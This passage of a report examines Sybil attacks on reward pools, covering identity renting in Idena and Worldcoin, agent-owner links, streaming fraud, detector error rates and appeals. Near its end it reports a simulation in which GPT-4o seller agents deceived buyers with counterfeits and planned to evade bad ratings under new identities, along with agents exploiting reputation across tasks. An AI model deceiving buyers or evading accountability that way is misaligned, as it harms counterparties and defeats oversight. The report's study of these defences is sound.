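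The price may since have fallen. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts advertised for as little as 50 cents each, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. The advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work or that many people have bought them. But a thousand identities would cost $30,000 at the 2023 price and $500 at the advertised price, so an operator can't safely assume the higher figure.

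World lets people reclaim a credential with a second scan, which makes a purchase less reliable. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* gives a formula for the effect of a similar measure in a system with deposits. If a fraction *r* of the people who sell their identities later reclaim them, along with the buyer's deposit, each identity that the buyer keeps costs an extra

*deposit × r ÷ (1 − r)*.

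With a $100 deposit, that adds $11 if a tenth of sellers come back and $100 if half do. But sellers have to know they can come back. Worldcoin said in 2023 that its precautions did not fully prevent collusion.

World can also check that the person who was scanned is still present. Its service for Zoom calls compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and the video feed (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). A successful check lasts 24 hours by default. A pool could require a selfie before each payout, so anyone who had bought an account would need the seller's help every time.

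The loss of privacy is harder to measure than the price. World keeps the signed Orb image on the user's phone instead of in a central database. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner nevertheless ordered the project to stop scanning in 2024 and called its collection of images "unnecessary and excessive". Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete data in 2025, and the Philippine privacy regulator told it to stop operating that October. Both found that offering people digital tokens had undermined their consent. *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (Buterin, 2023) adds coercion by authoritarian governments to the risks critics have raised.

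### How Idena's humans became rentals

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, gives the clearest evidence of what happens when each verified human earns a regular payment. It verified people through live sessions instead of scans. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged on at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each by choosing the order of pictures that told a sensible story. Hardly anyone could solve two sets in that time.

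Each session took an honest newcomer about 15 minutes and didn't require them to reveal a name, face or document. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, judged that Idena had provided proof of personhood, given that AI couldn't solve the puzzles at the time.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the password could withdraw the stake straight after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. Because the stake came out of earnings, newcomers needed no savings to join.

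Organisers hired people to attend the sessions instead of buying accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, traced payments on the blockchain and found groups of accounts that all sent their earnings to the same place. One Russian organiser admitted to having more than 500 participants, and an Indonesian one had over 1,400 paid accounts. Many participants used modified software that hid their account's secret key from them, so they could not take the stake or the earnings.

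By May 2022, at least 40 percent of accounts belonged to 23 organisers, who controlled about 48 percent of the rewards, and three of them controlled 24 percent. The evidence is partly indirect, because people who willingly let somebody manage their accounts would produce the same payments. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that such an arrangement would have left behind more advertisements and customer complaints. Two of the three researchers held Idena's tokens and one had helped found it, but these ties gave them little reason to exaggerate its failure.

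An account's median reward was $14 per session. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median hourly wages of $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so 15 minutes of work was worth about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia. An organiser who paid ten times those amounts would still have kept more than half of the reward.

Idena tried putting warnings on its puzzles, with little effect. In March 2021 it let organisers run many accounts openly from one computer. Each group got a single vote, but every account in it still earned a full reward. The outcome by May 2022 was very different for votes and for money:

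| Accounts | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run individually | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In groups of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Counting each group once protected the votes, at least from groups that were publicly known. But paying each account separately encouraged groups to grow, especially since they had become cheaper to run. If a reward pool also pays per account, its money will probably go to the organisers of such groups.

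### Why rents stay low

Idena's puzzles kept out machines but did not raise the price of renting a person's identity. The price people will accept depends on what they would otherwise get from that identity. Someone who knows how to collect $14 alone has no reason to accept a dollar instead. Many participants evidently didn't know how, or found the software, the internet connection and the currency exchange too much trouble. An operator can raise the rental price by making direct participation easy and by paying people in a form they can use.

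This works less well for votes. A ballot in a budget vote earns its holder nothing, so even an honest person who cares little about the result may rent it out for a small sum. An organiser who collects enough ballots can win the whole budget, and the rent need not rise with the size of that budget because it only has to cover the holder's inconvenience.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* gives rough estimates of what an extra identity would cost, at about $30 for Proof of Humanity, $50 for BrightID and $20 a month for Idena. These figures assume the attacker hires real people, and they could be too high, judging by the Idena wages. An operator can get a better estimate by offering to rent a few identities, or by asking participants in poorer regions what they have been offered.

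### Personhood credentials since 2024

Systems such as World's combine the organisation that checks people with the technology that carries the proof. *Personhood credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general arrangement in which various trusted issuers could give each person at most one credential. A website could then limit accounts per credential without learning the holder's identity. The proposal aims to stop one person from posing as many people, not to remove AI-run accounts, many of which are harmless.

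Porcelli still describes this as a concept that has not been deployed, but several of its parts now exist. European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet. The wallet holds a set of identity data that must be unique within that country. The European Commission has also urged governments to offer, by the end of 2026, an age-verification system in which a provider checks a person once and issues anonymous proofs of age for use at many websites.

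*Clear Human Web* would use the same approach for personhood. The wallet shows its identity data to one registered issuer, which returns a limited number of digital tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing their contents, so it can't recognise them later. The holder uses up a token at each website, and the token reveals only that a verified person is behind the visit.

A pool operator would have to choose the token limit carefully, because an owner who gets five tokens per month can claim five shares. Even a limit of one works only if wallets stop people from presenting themselves to the issuer under several pseudonyms, and Porcelli says wallets don't yet do this. Someone entitled to wallets in two countries might also qualify twice. Anonymity matters most for donors and voters, because an operator who pays winners by bank transfer will learn their names anyway.

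PACT and MoLE, two less demanding designs, let a browser prove that its user has something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. But Porcelli points out that an attacker pays no more for these than anyone else does. Porcelli also lists people renting out their own proofs as a threat to *Clear Human Web*. A government credential may be harder to forge than an Idena account, but its holder can still answer a request for someone else.

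### One owner, many agents

Even a perfect uniqueness check would do little to distinguish legitimate AI agents from an attacker's. One person may reasonably run a research agent, a shopping agent and twenty coding agents, while an attacker can create a thousand agents that are all distinct programs with valid credentials.

Whether a pool pays per agent or per owner can change what people receive, even when nobody is cheating. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, about 88 for each person behind them. Suppose a $1.5 million pool paid every agent equally. An owner with one agent would get $1, and an owner with 1,000 agents would get $1,000. If the pool paid every owner equally, both would get about $88.

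A theorem in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* supports limiting the share of identities one owner can hold. In the paper's trading system, lying gains an owner almost nothing in a large market, but only if every owner's share of the identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. An owner who maintains a 5 percent share can still profit from lying, however many others join.

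To apply such limits, the operator should combine an owner's agents before using the payout formula. If 100 agents with the same owner each give $1 to a project under quadratic funding, they should count as one donor who gave $100, which attracts no match if nobody else donates. In a vote, the agents share one ballot, and in a bounty programme they share one allowance of open reports, with the owner deciding which agent uses it.

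All this requires a reliable link from each agent to its owner, and there were several attempts to create one in 2026. In March, World launched AgentKit, which lets an agent prove that a unique verified human is behind it, according to BlockEden.xyz's *AI Agents Need Proof of Humanity*. *Clear Human Web* would let programs use their owners' tokens, so an agent draws on its owner's quota instead of getting its own.

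Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a signed authorisation that states who issued it, which agent holds it, what the agent may do and when the permission ends. Kroehl works for MolTrust, which runs the system. In one example, an agent may take up to 20 actions an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. for three months. That allows 240 actions a day, but an owner with 100 such agents could take 24,000, so the pool still has to add up the actions of all agents with the same issuer.

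*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar link to a responsible human, along with fingerprints of each agent's model and behaviour. The fingerprints could reveal a secret change of model, but they are less useful for counting owners because thousands of unrelated people may run the same model.

None of these links is yet a common standard. *Toward Web 4.0* found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached their final form. Kroehl notes that Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents requires a record of who authorised each agent, and that the US standards agency NIST began work on agent standards the following month.

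Even a finished standard would establish only that someone authorised the agent, not that the same person keeps the money. Delegation could also make identities cheaper to rent. Idena's participants had to turn up every few weeks, while someone who signs a three-month authorisation for an agent can forget about it. An operator can make renting harder by requiring a fresh signature for each payout and sending the money to an account in the signer's name.

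One person can own several companies, so if a pool accepts companies as owners, that person can get another identity for the price of registering another company. The operator can prevent this by applying the limit to the people who ultimately control each company, although checking ownership takes time and requires accurate company records.

### Bittensor's limited places

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, charges for each program's place instead of checking who owns the program. It consists of contests called subnets, each for one kind of task. Programs called miners do the work, and participants called validators score it. The network creates new tokens and gives miners a share based on their scores.

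In 2025, a Bittensor subnet usually had 256 places, and validators could fill up to 64 of them. Newcomers paid a non-refundable registration fee that rose when many people joined and fell when few did. Once a subnet was full, each newcomer replaced one of the worst-performing miners, though the rules briefly protected recent arrivals. Bittensor changes its rules often, so these settings are an example and may no longer be current.

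Because places are limited, validators (the people or programs that do the judging) have at most a few hundred miners to test, however cheap AI agents become. But one owner can still take many places by registering copies of a good program. If all 192 miners in a subnet score equally well and one owner runs 48 of them, that owner collects a quarter of the miners' money. Some subnets have responded by giving almost all of that money to the best miner, so that identical copies earn their owner nothing extra.

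The fee is also harder on newcomers than on established owners. Suppose registration costs $300 and a successful miner earns $20 a day. Someone who copies a proven program can expect to recover the fee in 15 days. A newcomer with an untested idea pays the same $300 and may lose their place within a week. If half of new ideas fail that quickly, newcomers pay an average of $600 for each idea that survives.

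The best-known manipulation came from validators, who earned more when their scores agreed with those of others. The scores were public, so some validators copied them and collected rewards without testing any miners. Validators had a stake in the contest because they had paid for a place, but this didn't give them a reason to do the testing. Bittensor then introduced a way for them to submit concealed scores and reveal them later, when copying would be less useful.

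### Whom each cost keeps out

Every identity cost excludes some honest people, and the excluded group differs from one method to the next:

| Method | Honest newcomers it may exclude | What the others give up |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | People with little cash | The fee and a payment record |
| Stake | People with no savings | Use of the money |
| Computing work | People with slow devices | Time and electricity |
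| Account age | Anyone new | Months of earnings and a fresh start |
| Vouching | People without connections | Information about whom they know |
| Documents | People without papers | Name, photograph and document number |
| Iris scan | People far from a scanner | A biometric record |
| Live session | People who are busy or offline at that hour | A few minutes, repeatedly |

The objection that fees favour the rich is right about flat fees. At the wages estimated for Idena's participants, a $20 fee would take about 28 hours of work in Indonesia and nine in Russia. Buterin argues that for online services in general, a price that deters attackers can be too high for honest users with low incomes. Lowering the fee for poor countries would help honest entrants there, but attackers would then register there too.

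Deducting the fee from an entrant's first payouts would at least remove the need for cash up front. With a $20 fee, a fake identity that earned $50 would still keep only $30. This wouldn't protect reviewers, however, because worthless entries would earn nothing and so never pay the fee.

Credentials don't depend on income, but they can exclude people completely. A refugee without a passport can save up for a fee, but may have no way to get the right document. Accepting several kinds of credential is therefore fairer than insisting on one. Buterin has argued for a mixture of identity systems over a single global one, according to DL News. However, if a pool accepts four unconnected credentials, one person may get four identities, and an attacker who wants a thousand will choose whichever credential is cheapest to rent.

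The operator can reduce this conflict by asking for more proof only as an account earns more. If the cheapest identity rents for $5 a month, the pool can let each account collect up to $5 a month without further checks, because someone who rented a thousand identities would only break even. People who earn more could choose between a document, a scan and a stake built up from their earnings. Someone without a document could still take part from the first day, although they might need months to build a large enough stake to collect a full share.

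## Detecting coordinated entries and withholding payment

Detection raises the price of every fake identity that gets through. If an identity costs *c* and the operator catches a fraction *d* of fakes before paying them, an owner spends an average of

*c ÷ (1 − d)*

for each fake that collects money. Catching 95 percent turns a $1 identity into a $20 one. That protects a pool that pays $15 per identity, but not one that pays $50. If identities are free, they stay free however good the detector is, so detection can't replace an identity cost.

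The formula assumes that the operator still holds the money when it catches a fake. Suppose a monthly check catches 20 percent of the fakes still in the pool. If the operator pays right after each check, a fake collects four payments on average before it is caught. If the operator holds each payment until the account has passed three more checks, the average falls to about two. Honest entrants also wait three months longer, which is hardest on people who live on the income.

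### Signs of a common owner

Operators look for accounts that are more alike, or more closely connected, than separate people's accounts usually are. The accounts may have received their first money from the same source or may send their earnings to the same place, as the accounts of Idena's hired participants did. They may act at the same times or submit nearly identical work. They may also form a closed group whose members rate one another and hardly anyone else.

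All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A company may fund accounts for its customers, a deadline makes strangers submit in the same hour, and people who use the same AI model get similar text. Specialists in a small field review one another. Bara found that similar wording was a poor guide to whether reports had a common source. An operator has stronger evidence of coordination when several unrelated signs appear together.

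*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* applied the funding signal to ratings of AI agents in ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026. It grouped reviewers whose first money came from the same account, directly or through intermediaries, and flagged them as Sybils.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
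| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

The behaviour of some flagged groups supports the flags. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of only three agents. These patterns look much more like automation than customers' opinions, but the study reports no error rate for the funding signal.

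The last column matters most to a pool that pays by rating. On two of the three blockchains, removing the flagged ratings left most agents with no score, so an operator who planned to filter out the fakes afterwards would have had almost nothing to base payments on. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the ban covers only the owner's known accounts, and a rating on Base cost a median of $0.0027.

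Asking reviewers for evidence of a purchase didn't help either, because nobody checked it. On Base, reviewers claimed to have proof of payment for 770 ratings, and the study flagged 713 of those ratings, or 92.6 percent. It flagged ratings without evidence at the same rate.

The study traced 669 of the ratings to real transactions, but 668 of those paid into a single escrow account that holds money for many agents, which doesn't establish that the rated agent received anything. An owner could also have hired their own agent and lost only the fees. But some of the flagged reviewers may have been real customers of a platform that had funded their accounts. The study recommends accepting a proof only if the payment reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the rating. A pool would also need some assurance that the money didn't go back to the person who paid it.

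### Fake streams and AI-generated music

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

Suppose the earlier service, which shares $70,000 a month among creators, uses the pro-rata rule. If AI-generated tracks get 2 percent of plays and 85 percent of those plays are fake, $1,190 goes to the fake plays and $210 to the real plays of those tracks. Removing the fake plays returns the $1,190 to plays by real listeners. Excluding AI music altogether would free up only about $210 more, and that money would come from tracks that real subscribers had played.

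The real split could differ, because 85 percent is the top of Deezer's range and comes from an earlier year than the upload figure. Deezer also licenses its AI-music detector to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

Deezer excludes any manipulated streams it detects from royalty payments. It labels tracks it detects as fully AI-generated and keeps them out of recommendations and editorial playlists, but they can still earn money from real plays. Deezer had labeled and restricted more than 42 million tracks in this way by August 2026. It says that removing such tracks or ending their payments would need careful consideration. It plans to let users hide them from search before the end of the year.

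Many people have AI-generated music in their playlists without knowing it. Deezer (2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey the company commissioned, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none, and 41 percent wanted to be able to filter out AI-generated music. One track in a playlist may amount to very little listening, but it is enough to show that people as well as bots play this music.

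Spotify went further in October 2026, when it removed 75 million songs as "AI-generated slop or spam" and kept another 50 million out of its recommendations (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). Removing a song stops its real plays as well as its fake ones.

An operator needs separate tests for how a track was made and who is playing it. Either test can be wrong, since an audio detector can flag a musician's own recording as AI-generated and a fraud detector can flag a devoted fan's plays as automated. An operator that wants a pool to be only for human work should say so in the rules rather than call every AI-generated track fraudulent, which would accuse people who haven't faked anything.

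### Spotify's threshold and its fines

At the end of 2023, Spotify announced that a track would need at least 1,000 streams in the past year to earn royalties. Streams of tracks below the threshold don't count in the pro-rata division, so the money those tracks would have earned goes to the other tracks.

The threshold works mainly against large catalogues of rarely played songs. At half a cent a play, a song with 999 plays loses about $5 a year. A musician with a dozen such songs loses $60. The owner of 100,000 songs with 500 plays each loses $250,000, whether the plays are real or fake.

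A minimum play count is a much weaker defence against someone who can fake plays in bulk. At their 2017 pace, each of Michael Smith's accounts could have qualified a song in less than two days, and all 1,040 together could have qualified about 241,000 songs a year. Each song would have needed fewer than three plays a day, which would hardly have stood out.

Yu argues that a threshold can increase fraud. The threshold changes nothing if cheats already buy more plays per track than it requires. If it is slightly above what they would otherwise buy, each of them buys a few more plays to qualify. The extra plays reduce the value of every play, so honest artists earn less. The cheats also earn less, because they are buying more plays than is best for them.

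The harm may be small. Suppose ten equally popular artists have all the real listeners, 100 cheats have none, and each $10 fake account can generate four times the average number of plays without being caught. By Yu's formulas, each cheat buys plays equal to 5.94 percent of all real plays. A threshold just above that level would make them all buy more, but at 6 percent they would make no profit. Fake plays could therefore rise by only about 1 percent before some of the cheats gave up. Yu limits the argument to thresholds that are not too high and leaves open the effects of higher ones.

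Spotify also charges for artificial streaming. Ghosh and colleagues describe these charges as fines that Spotify issues when it considers too many streams fraudulent. A fine can deter fraud that withholding payment alone would not. Suppose a fake account costs $10, earns $57 and has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If the operator only withholds the money, the account's owner still makes an average profit of $18.50. A fine of $37 for each account caught would reduce that average to zero.

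Anyone can aim bots at somebody else's songs. If the operator only withholds the money from fake plays, the victim loses nothing they had earned. A fine, though, would let a rival harm an artist for the price of a few accounts. The operator should therefore fine people only if it has evidence of who ordered the plays.

### Why no search can promise to find the worst offenders

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under pro-rata, it is computationally intractable in general to rank artists by how much they could have gained from fake accounts, which an operator might want to do to decide whom to investigate first.

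They look for suspicious artists instead of suspicious users because some people really do play music for most of the day. For a group of artists and a set of users, they calculate

*what the group earns with those users − what it would earn without them − the users' fees*.

The group's potentially suspicious profit is the most that any set of users adds to the group's payout, minus what those users paid in subscriptions. In the earlier example of a service with 100 subscribers, an extra $10 account that played one owner's songs 2,000 times brought that owner about $118, so the suspicious profit is $108. It would be the same if the account belonged to a fan who left the album on all day, so a high figure is only a reason to investigate.

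An owner can escape a search for single artists by spreading the fake plays over many names, but a search with no limit on group size would also flag honest artists with dedicated fans. Ghosh and colleagues therefore limit the group to *k* artists and ask whether any such group has a suspicious profit above a given amount. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve it quickly in every case as the service grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

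A simplified case illustrates how hard it is to find the most suspicious group of artists. Suppose every heavy listener splits their plays equally between two artists and sends them $16 in total. If a group includes both artists, the listener adds $6 to its suspicious profit after the $10 fee. If it includes only one, it receives $8, which is less than the fee, so the listener adds nothing. The most suspicious group is then the one that includes both artists for the most heavy listeners. Finding it is like finding the ten people in a large social network with the most friendships among them, which is a well-known hard problem. With just 1,000 artists, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten.

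The proof concerns finding the right answer in every possible case from play counts alone, so it doesn't rule out detecting fraud. Approximate methods may still find many offenders, and operators have other data, such as the locations and listening patterns that Spotify uses. But operators can't assume that an approximate search has found the worst group.

The search is unnecessary under the user-centric rule, which is fraud-proof and so keeps every group's suspicious profit at zero or below.

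### How often a flag is wrong

If few entrants are fake, many of those a detector flags can be honest, even if its error rates are low. Suppose it catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest entrants. If 200 of 10,000 entrants are fake, it flags 190 of them and 98 of the 9,800 honest entrants, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If half the entrants are fake, only about 1 percent of its flags are wrong.

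| Share of entrants who are fake | Fakes flagged | Honest entrants flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48 | 100 | 68% |
| 2% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

The same detector's flags therefore become less reliable as a pool's other defences improve. If a new payout rule and a higher identity cost cut the share of fakes from 50 percent to 2 percent, an operator who used to withhold payment on every flag should no longer do so automatically.

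A second check can restore most of the accuracy. Suppose reviewers look at all 288 flags in the 2 percent case, clear 90 percent of the honest entrants and confirm 90 percent of the fakes. About 171 fakes and ten honest entrants remain, so about 5 percent of the remaining flags are wrong. At 15 minutes per case, the review takes 72 hours. It works only if the reviewers use evidence that the detector didn't. If they look at the same funding records, they will probably repeat many of the detector's mistakes.

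Repeated checks also increase an honest entrant's chance of being wrongly flagged. If that chance is 1 percent each month and the errors are independent, the entrant has about an 11 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same people may be flagged repeatedly because whatever made them look suspicious hasn't changed.

### What token giveaways reveal about labels

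Cryptocurrency projects that run airdrops, or token giveaways, have to decide which accounts are Sybils, meaning multiple accounts controlled by the same person. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) used data from a giveaway tied to a token that the exchange Binance issues to customers who pass its identity checks. Of the 193,701 addresses in the final dataset, 23,240 (12 percent) were labelled as Sybils.

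The researchers first identified suspects by analyzing addresses manually and grouping similar ones. They then counted an address as a confirmed Sybil if its owner didn't appeal or if the appeal failed after a manual review. This is more careful than using the first list of suspects, but some honest people won't appeal, because they never hear about the accusation or decide that the tokens aren't worth an argument.

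Suppose half of the 98 honest entrants flagged in the earlier example appeal, nine in ten of those appeals succeed, and no fake entrants win an appeal. That clears 44 people. The other 54 count as confirmed fakes and make up 22 percent of the 244 flags that remain. If the operator uses those labels to train its next detector, the detector will learn to flag similar people, and a test against the same labels will count those mistakes as successes.

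The number of flagged addresses doesn't show how much money a giveaway lost. If every address had received the same amount, 12 percent of addresses would have taken 12 percent of the tokens, but many giveaways pay more for more activity. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) notes that earlier detection methods had not systematically modelled what attackers spend and earn. Without those figures, an operator can't tell whether a filter has made farming unprofitable or only removed the farmers who were easiest to detect. The paper also cites an argument that projects could sometimes use farmers to help a network grow, rather than only try to exclude them. That may make sense for a new currency that needs users, but less so for a pool that divides a fixed sum.

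### Paying a linked group once

An operator who suspects that several accounts have one owner can pay them as a single participant instead of excluding them. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) developed a version of this for people who sell data to train AI models.

Burnat and Davidson start with the Shapley value, which pays each contributor the average amount their data adds over all the orders in which contributors could join. Suppose two people's datasets are worth $1,000 together and nothing apart, so each person gets $500. If one of them splits their dataset between two accounts, and all three parts are needed, each account gets about $333 and the splitter collects about $667. They prove that no rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value and prevent all gains from splitting.

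Their alternative first links items that appear to be copies or close variants, using evidence such as a common source or a high similarity score. It then replaces each linked cluster with a standard version, so that ten copies count no more than one, calculates what the cluster adds, and divides the cluster's payment among its accounts.

In a simulated market with eight data providers, an owner who duplicated data and spread it over several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley rule. Payment by cluster cut this to 0.96 times. But an owner who split a dataset into parts with no overlap earned about 1.6 times the honest payment under both rules, because there were no copies to link. Catching such splits requires evidence about the accounts, such as who controls them.

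Linking accounts that belong to different people can be worse than doing nothing. When the researchers added a high rate of false links and divided each cluster's money equally among its accounts, the attacker's earnings rose to 2.46 times the honest payment, because equal division again rewards extra accounts. If an honest contributor and an attacker with nine accounts end up in one cluster, the attacker takes nine-tenths of its money. Dividing the money according to how many distinct items each account supplied more than halved the effect of the false links. Failing to link real copies did much less damage, by itself raising the attacker's earnings to only 1.13 times the honest payment.

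The best similarity cutoff also varied with the material. For one set of images, cutoffs of 0.90 or higher removed the attacker's gain. For a set of news texts, cutoffs of 0.90 or lower removed it, while 0.95 left the attacker with 1.78 times the honest payment. An operator therefore has to calibrate the cutoff on the kind of entries its pool receives.

For an equal-share pool, the idea is simpler. Suppose 100 accounts share $10,000 and the operator links ten of them:

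| Treatment of the ten linked accounts | The ten together receive | Each of the other 90 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate shares | $1,000 | $100 |
| One share | $110 | $110 |
| Exclusion | $0 | $111 |

A single share is exactly what one owner of all ten accounts would have received by entering honestly. If the accounts belong to ten strangers, each gets $11 instead of nothing. Small groups linked by mistake benefit most. Two housemates, for example, would each get about half a share, and the operator could pay the rest after an appeal.

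However, paying a single share hardly punishes an owner who gets caught. Suppose accounts cost $1 each and the operator either links all ten or misses the whole group. If the operator excludes the owners it catches, it has to catch at least 88 percent of such groups to make using ten accounts not worthwhile. If it pays them a single share, it has to catch about 99 percent, because an owner who gets caught still receives the same share as an honest entrant and loses only the $9 spent on extra accounts. An operator could therefore pay one share when it suspects a link, and exclude people only when it has strong evidence of deception.

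*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* similarly recommends capping the combined influence that reviewers who share a funder have on ratings. A cap would also suit a budget vote, where each linked group could cast one ballot until its members prove that they are separate people.

### What appeals require

The operator should hold flagged accounts' shares in reserve until the deadline for appeals has passed, so that it can still pay anyone whose appeal succeeds. In an equal-share pool of $1 million with 10,000 entrants, the shares of the 288 flagged accounts in the earlier example total $28,800. After the deadline, the operator should pay the people it has cleared and, as with lost deposits, divide the rest among the other entrants rather than keep it.

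Entrants also need to know what they are accused of, because an honest one can't rebut a charge of "suspicious activity". The operator can name the entries concerned and the kind of link it found, such as shared funding, without publishing the exact cutoffs that would help an attacker. Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal and be able to accept several kinds of evidence. For example, two family members may be unable to prove that they don't share a computer, but each can join a video call.

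The effort an appeal takes has to be in proportion to the money owed. Someone owed $5 won't spend two hours collecting documents, so a demanding process excludes people with small claims. For small amounts, the operator could accept a first appeal after a brief identity check and save full investigations for larger claims.

AI agents can also write plausible appeals in bulk. If every flagged account can appeal separately, an owner with 1,000 accounts can overwhelm the reviewers who protect honest entrants. Treating a linked group as one case limits this, but any member should be able to ask for a separate hearing by proving who they are.

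The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of a detector's accuracy, because it leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of uncontested flags. If they check 100 flags in the 2 percent example and find that about 34 were wrong, the operator knows that it shouldn't withhold payment based on the detector alone. A random sample of unflagged accounts would help the operator estimate how many fakes the detector misses, but the sample would have to be large, because only about one in a thousand unflagged accounts in this example (10 of 9,712) is fake.

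## A worked design for a monthly pool open to AI agents

An invented pool pays $100,000 a month for software tools written by people or AI agents. It divides $70,000 according to subscribers' use of the tools and $20,000 by vote, and pays the other $10,000 in bounties to people who find security flaws in the tools. Even if each part seems safe when tested separately, one owner may be able to cheat the pool as a whole, because an identity bought for one part also works in the other two.

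The example assumes that:

- 10,000 people subscribe at $10 a month, and a sponsor covers staff and computers;
- 400 owners offer 500 tools between them;
- every subscriber passes an identity check and keeps a verified account, including its vote, after cancelling;
- agents can write tools and report flaws, but only under their owner's account;
- 2,000 honest people vote each month;
- an extra verified identity costs $20 on the black market and lasts at least a year unless the operator catches it;
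- a valid flaw earns $500, so the bounty money covers 20 a month.

The operator also gives newcomers a free first month and requires no deposit for their first bug report. The makers of the tools they use during the free month still get paid.

### A rule for each part

The operator divides the $70,000 by the user-centric rule, because a $10 account can then direct only $7. Paying by use alone would be riskier when agents can call one another's tools. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a group of five to ten colluding agents that mostly called one another. Of the four ranking methods it compared, the one based only on use gave the group the most weight.

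In the vote, each person divides 100 points among the tools, and each tool is paid in proportion to its total. Using simple totals prevents two kinds of manipulation that *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found in other designs. If the operator averages only the scores of people who gave a tool any points, five opponents can each give almost nothing to a tool with 20 supporters and cut its score by a fifth. If the operator adds up square roots of points, two voters who support different tools can each gain 41 percent more influence by giving half their points to the other's tool.

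For bounties, the operator requires a working proof and a $26 refundable deposit, because reviewers' time is likely to run out first.

The operator also keeps the right to check winners before paying them, as Colosseum did in its *Agent Hackathon*, a contest of the same size held in February 2026. Agents wrote the software, people voted, and judges chose the winners of up to $100,000. Owners had to claim their agents to receive prizes. In Circle's $30,000 contest for agents, some entrants tried to send digital tokens to the agent running it. An agent that administers a pool should therefore have no power to accept money or change results.

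### One identity, three sources of income

An owner who buys 200 identities for $4,000 casts 200 of the 2,200 votes and directs about $1,818 a month to their own tools. The owner recovers the $4,000 in the third month.

A designer who compared each part's first-month gain with the $20 price of an identity would miss the problem:

| Part | What one extra identity does | Gain in the first month |
|---|---|---|
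| Use | Directs an equal share of the $70,000 during its free month | $6.86 |
| Vote | Casts one of 2,200 votes | $9.09 |
| Bounties | Sends one report without a deposit, with a 1 percent chance of earning $500 | $5.00 |
| All three | | $20.95 |

The three parts together earn back the $20 per identity in the first month, though no single part does. The 200 identities bring in $4,191 that month, so the owner recovers the outlay two months sooner than by voting alone.

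The vote also pays every month, while the owner buys the identity only once. Over a year, each identity brings in about $121. A safe design therefore needs

*purchase price + running costs ≥ one-time gains in all parts + monthly gains in all parts × months of use*.

The operator can end both offers, which removes the one-time gains and leaves only the gain from voting. Newcomers can still try the tools for free, but their free month no longer generates payments, and their first report requires a deposit.

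A good record in one part of the pool should not excuse an account from checks in another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) tested an attack in which agents built a reputation on note-taking tasks and used it to win phone tasks they weren't competent to do. The attack worked even though the system's own test had supported using reputation across those two skills. If records carried over in this pool, someone could submit a few easy bug reports and then skip the identity check for voting.

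### What simulated sellers did with new names

AI agents may exploit disposable identities without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ran both buyers and sellers. Buyers saw a seller's ratings but learned a product's quality only after paying. Before acting, about 63 percent of sellers gave answers indicating they planned to return under a new identity.

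The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a stake that deceived buyers could collect. Average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14 per run, even though total sales rose. Passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one honestly, but a seller who was caught lost an $8 stake. Honest selling therefore earned more once buyers successfully challenged more than a quarter of the false claims. Sellers can escape bad ratings by taking a new name, but they can't recover a lost stake that way.

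The stake helped much less when the researchers told sellers they faced a price war. Counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with stakes and 9.8 without. Each result comes from only five runs of one model, so the direction matters more than the exact numbers.

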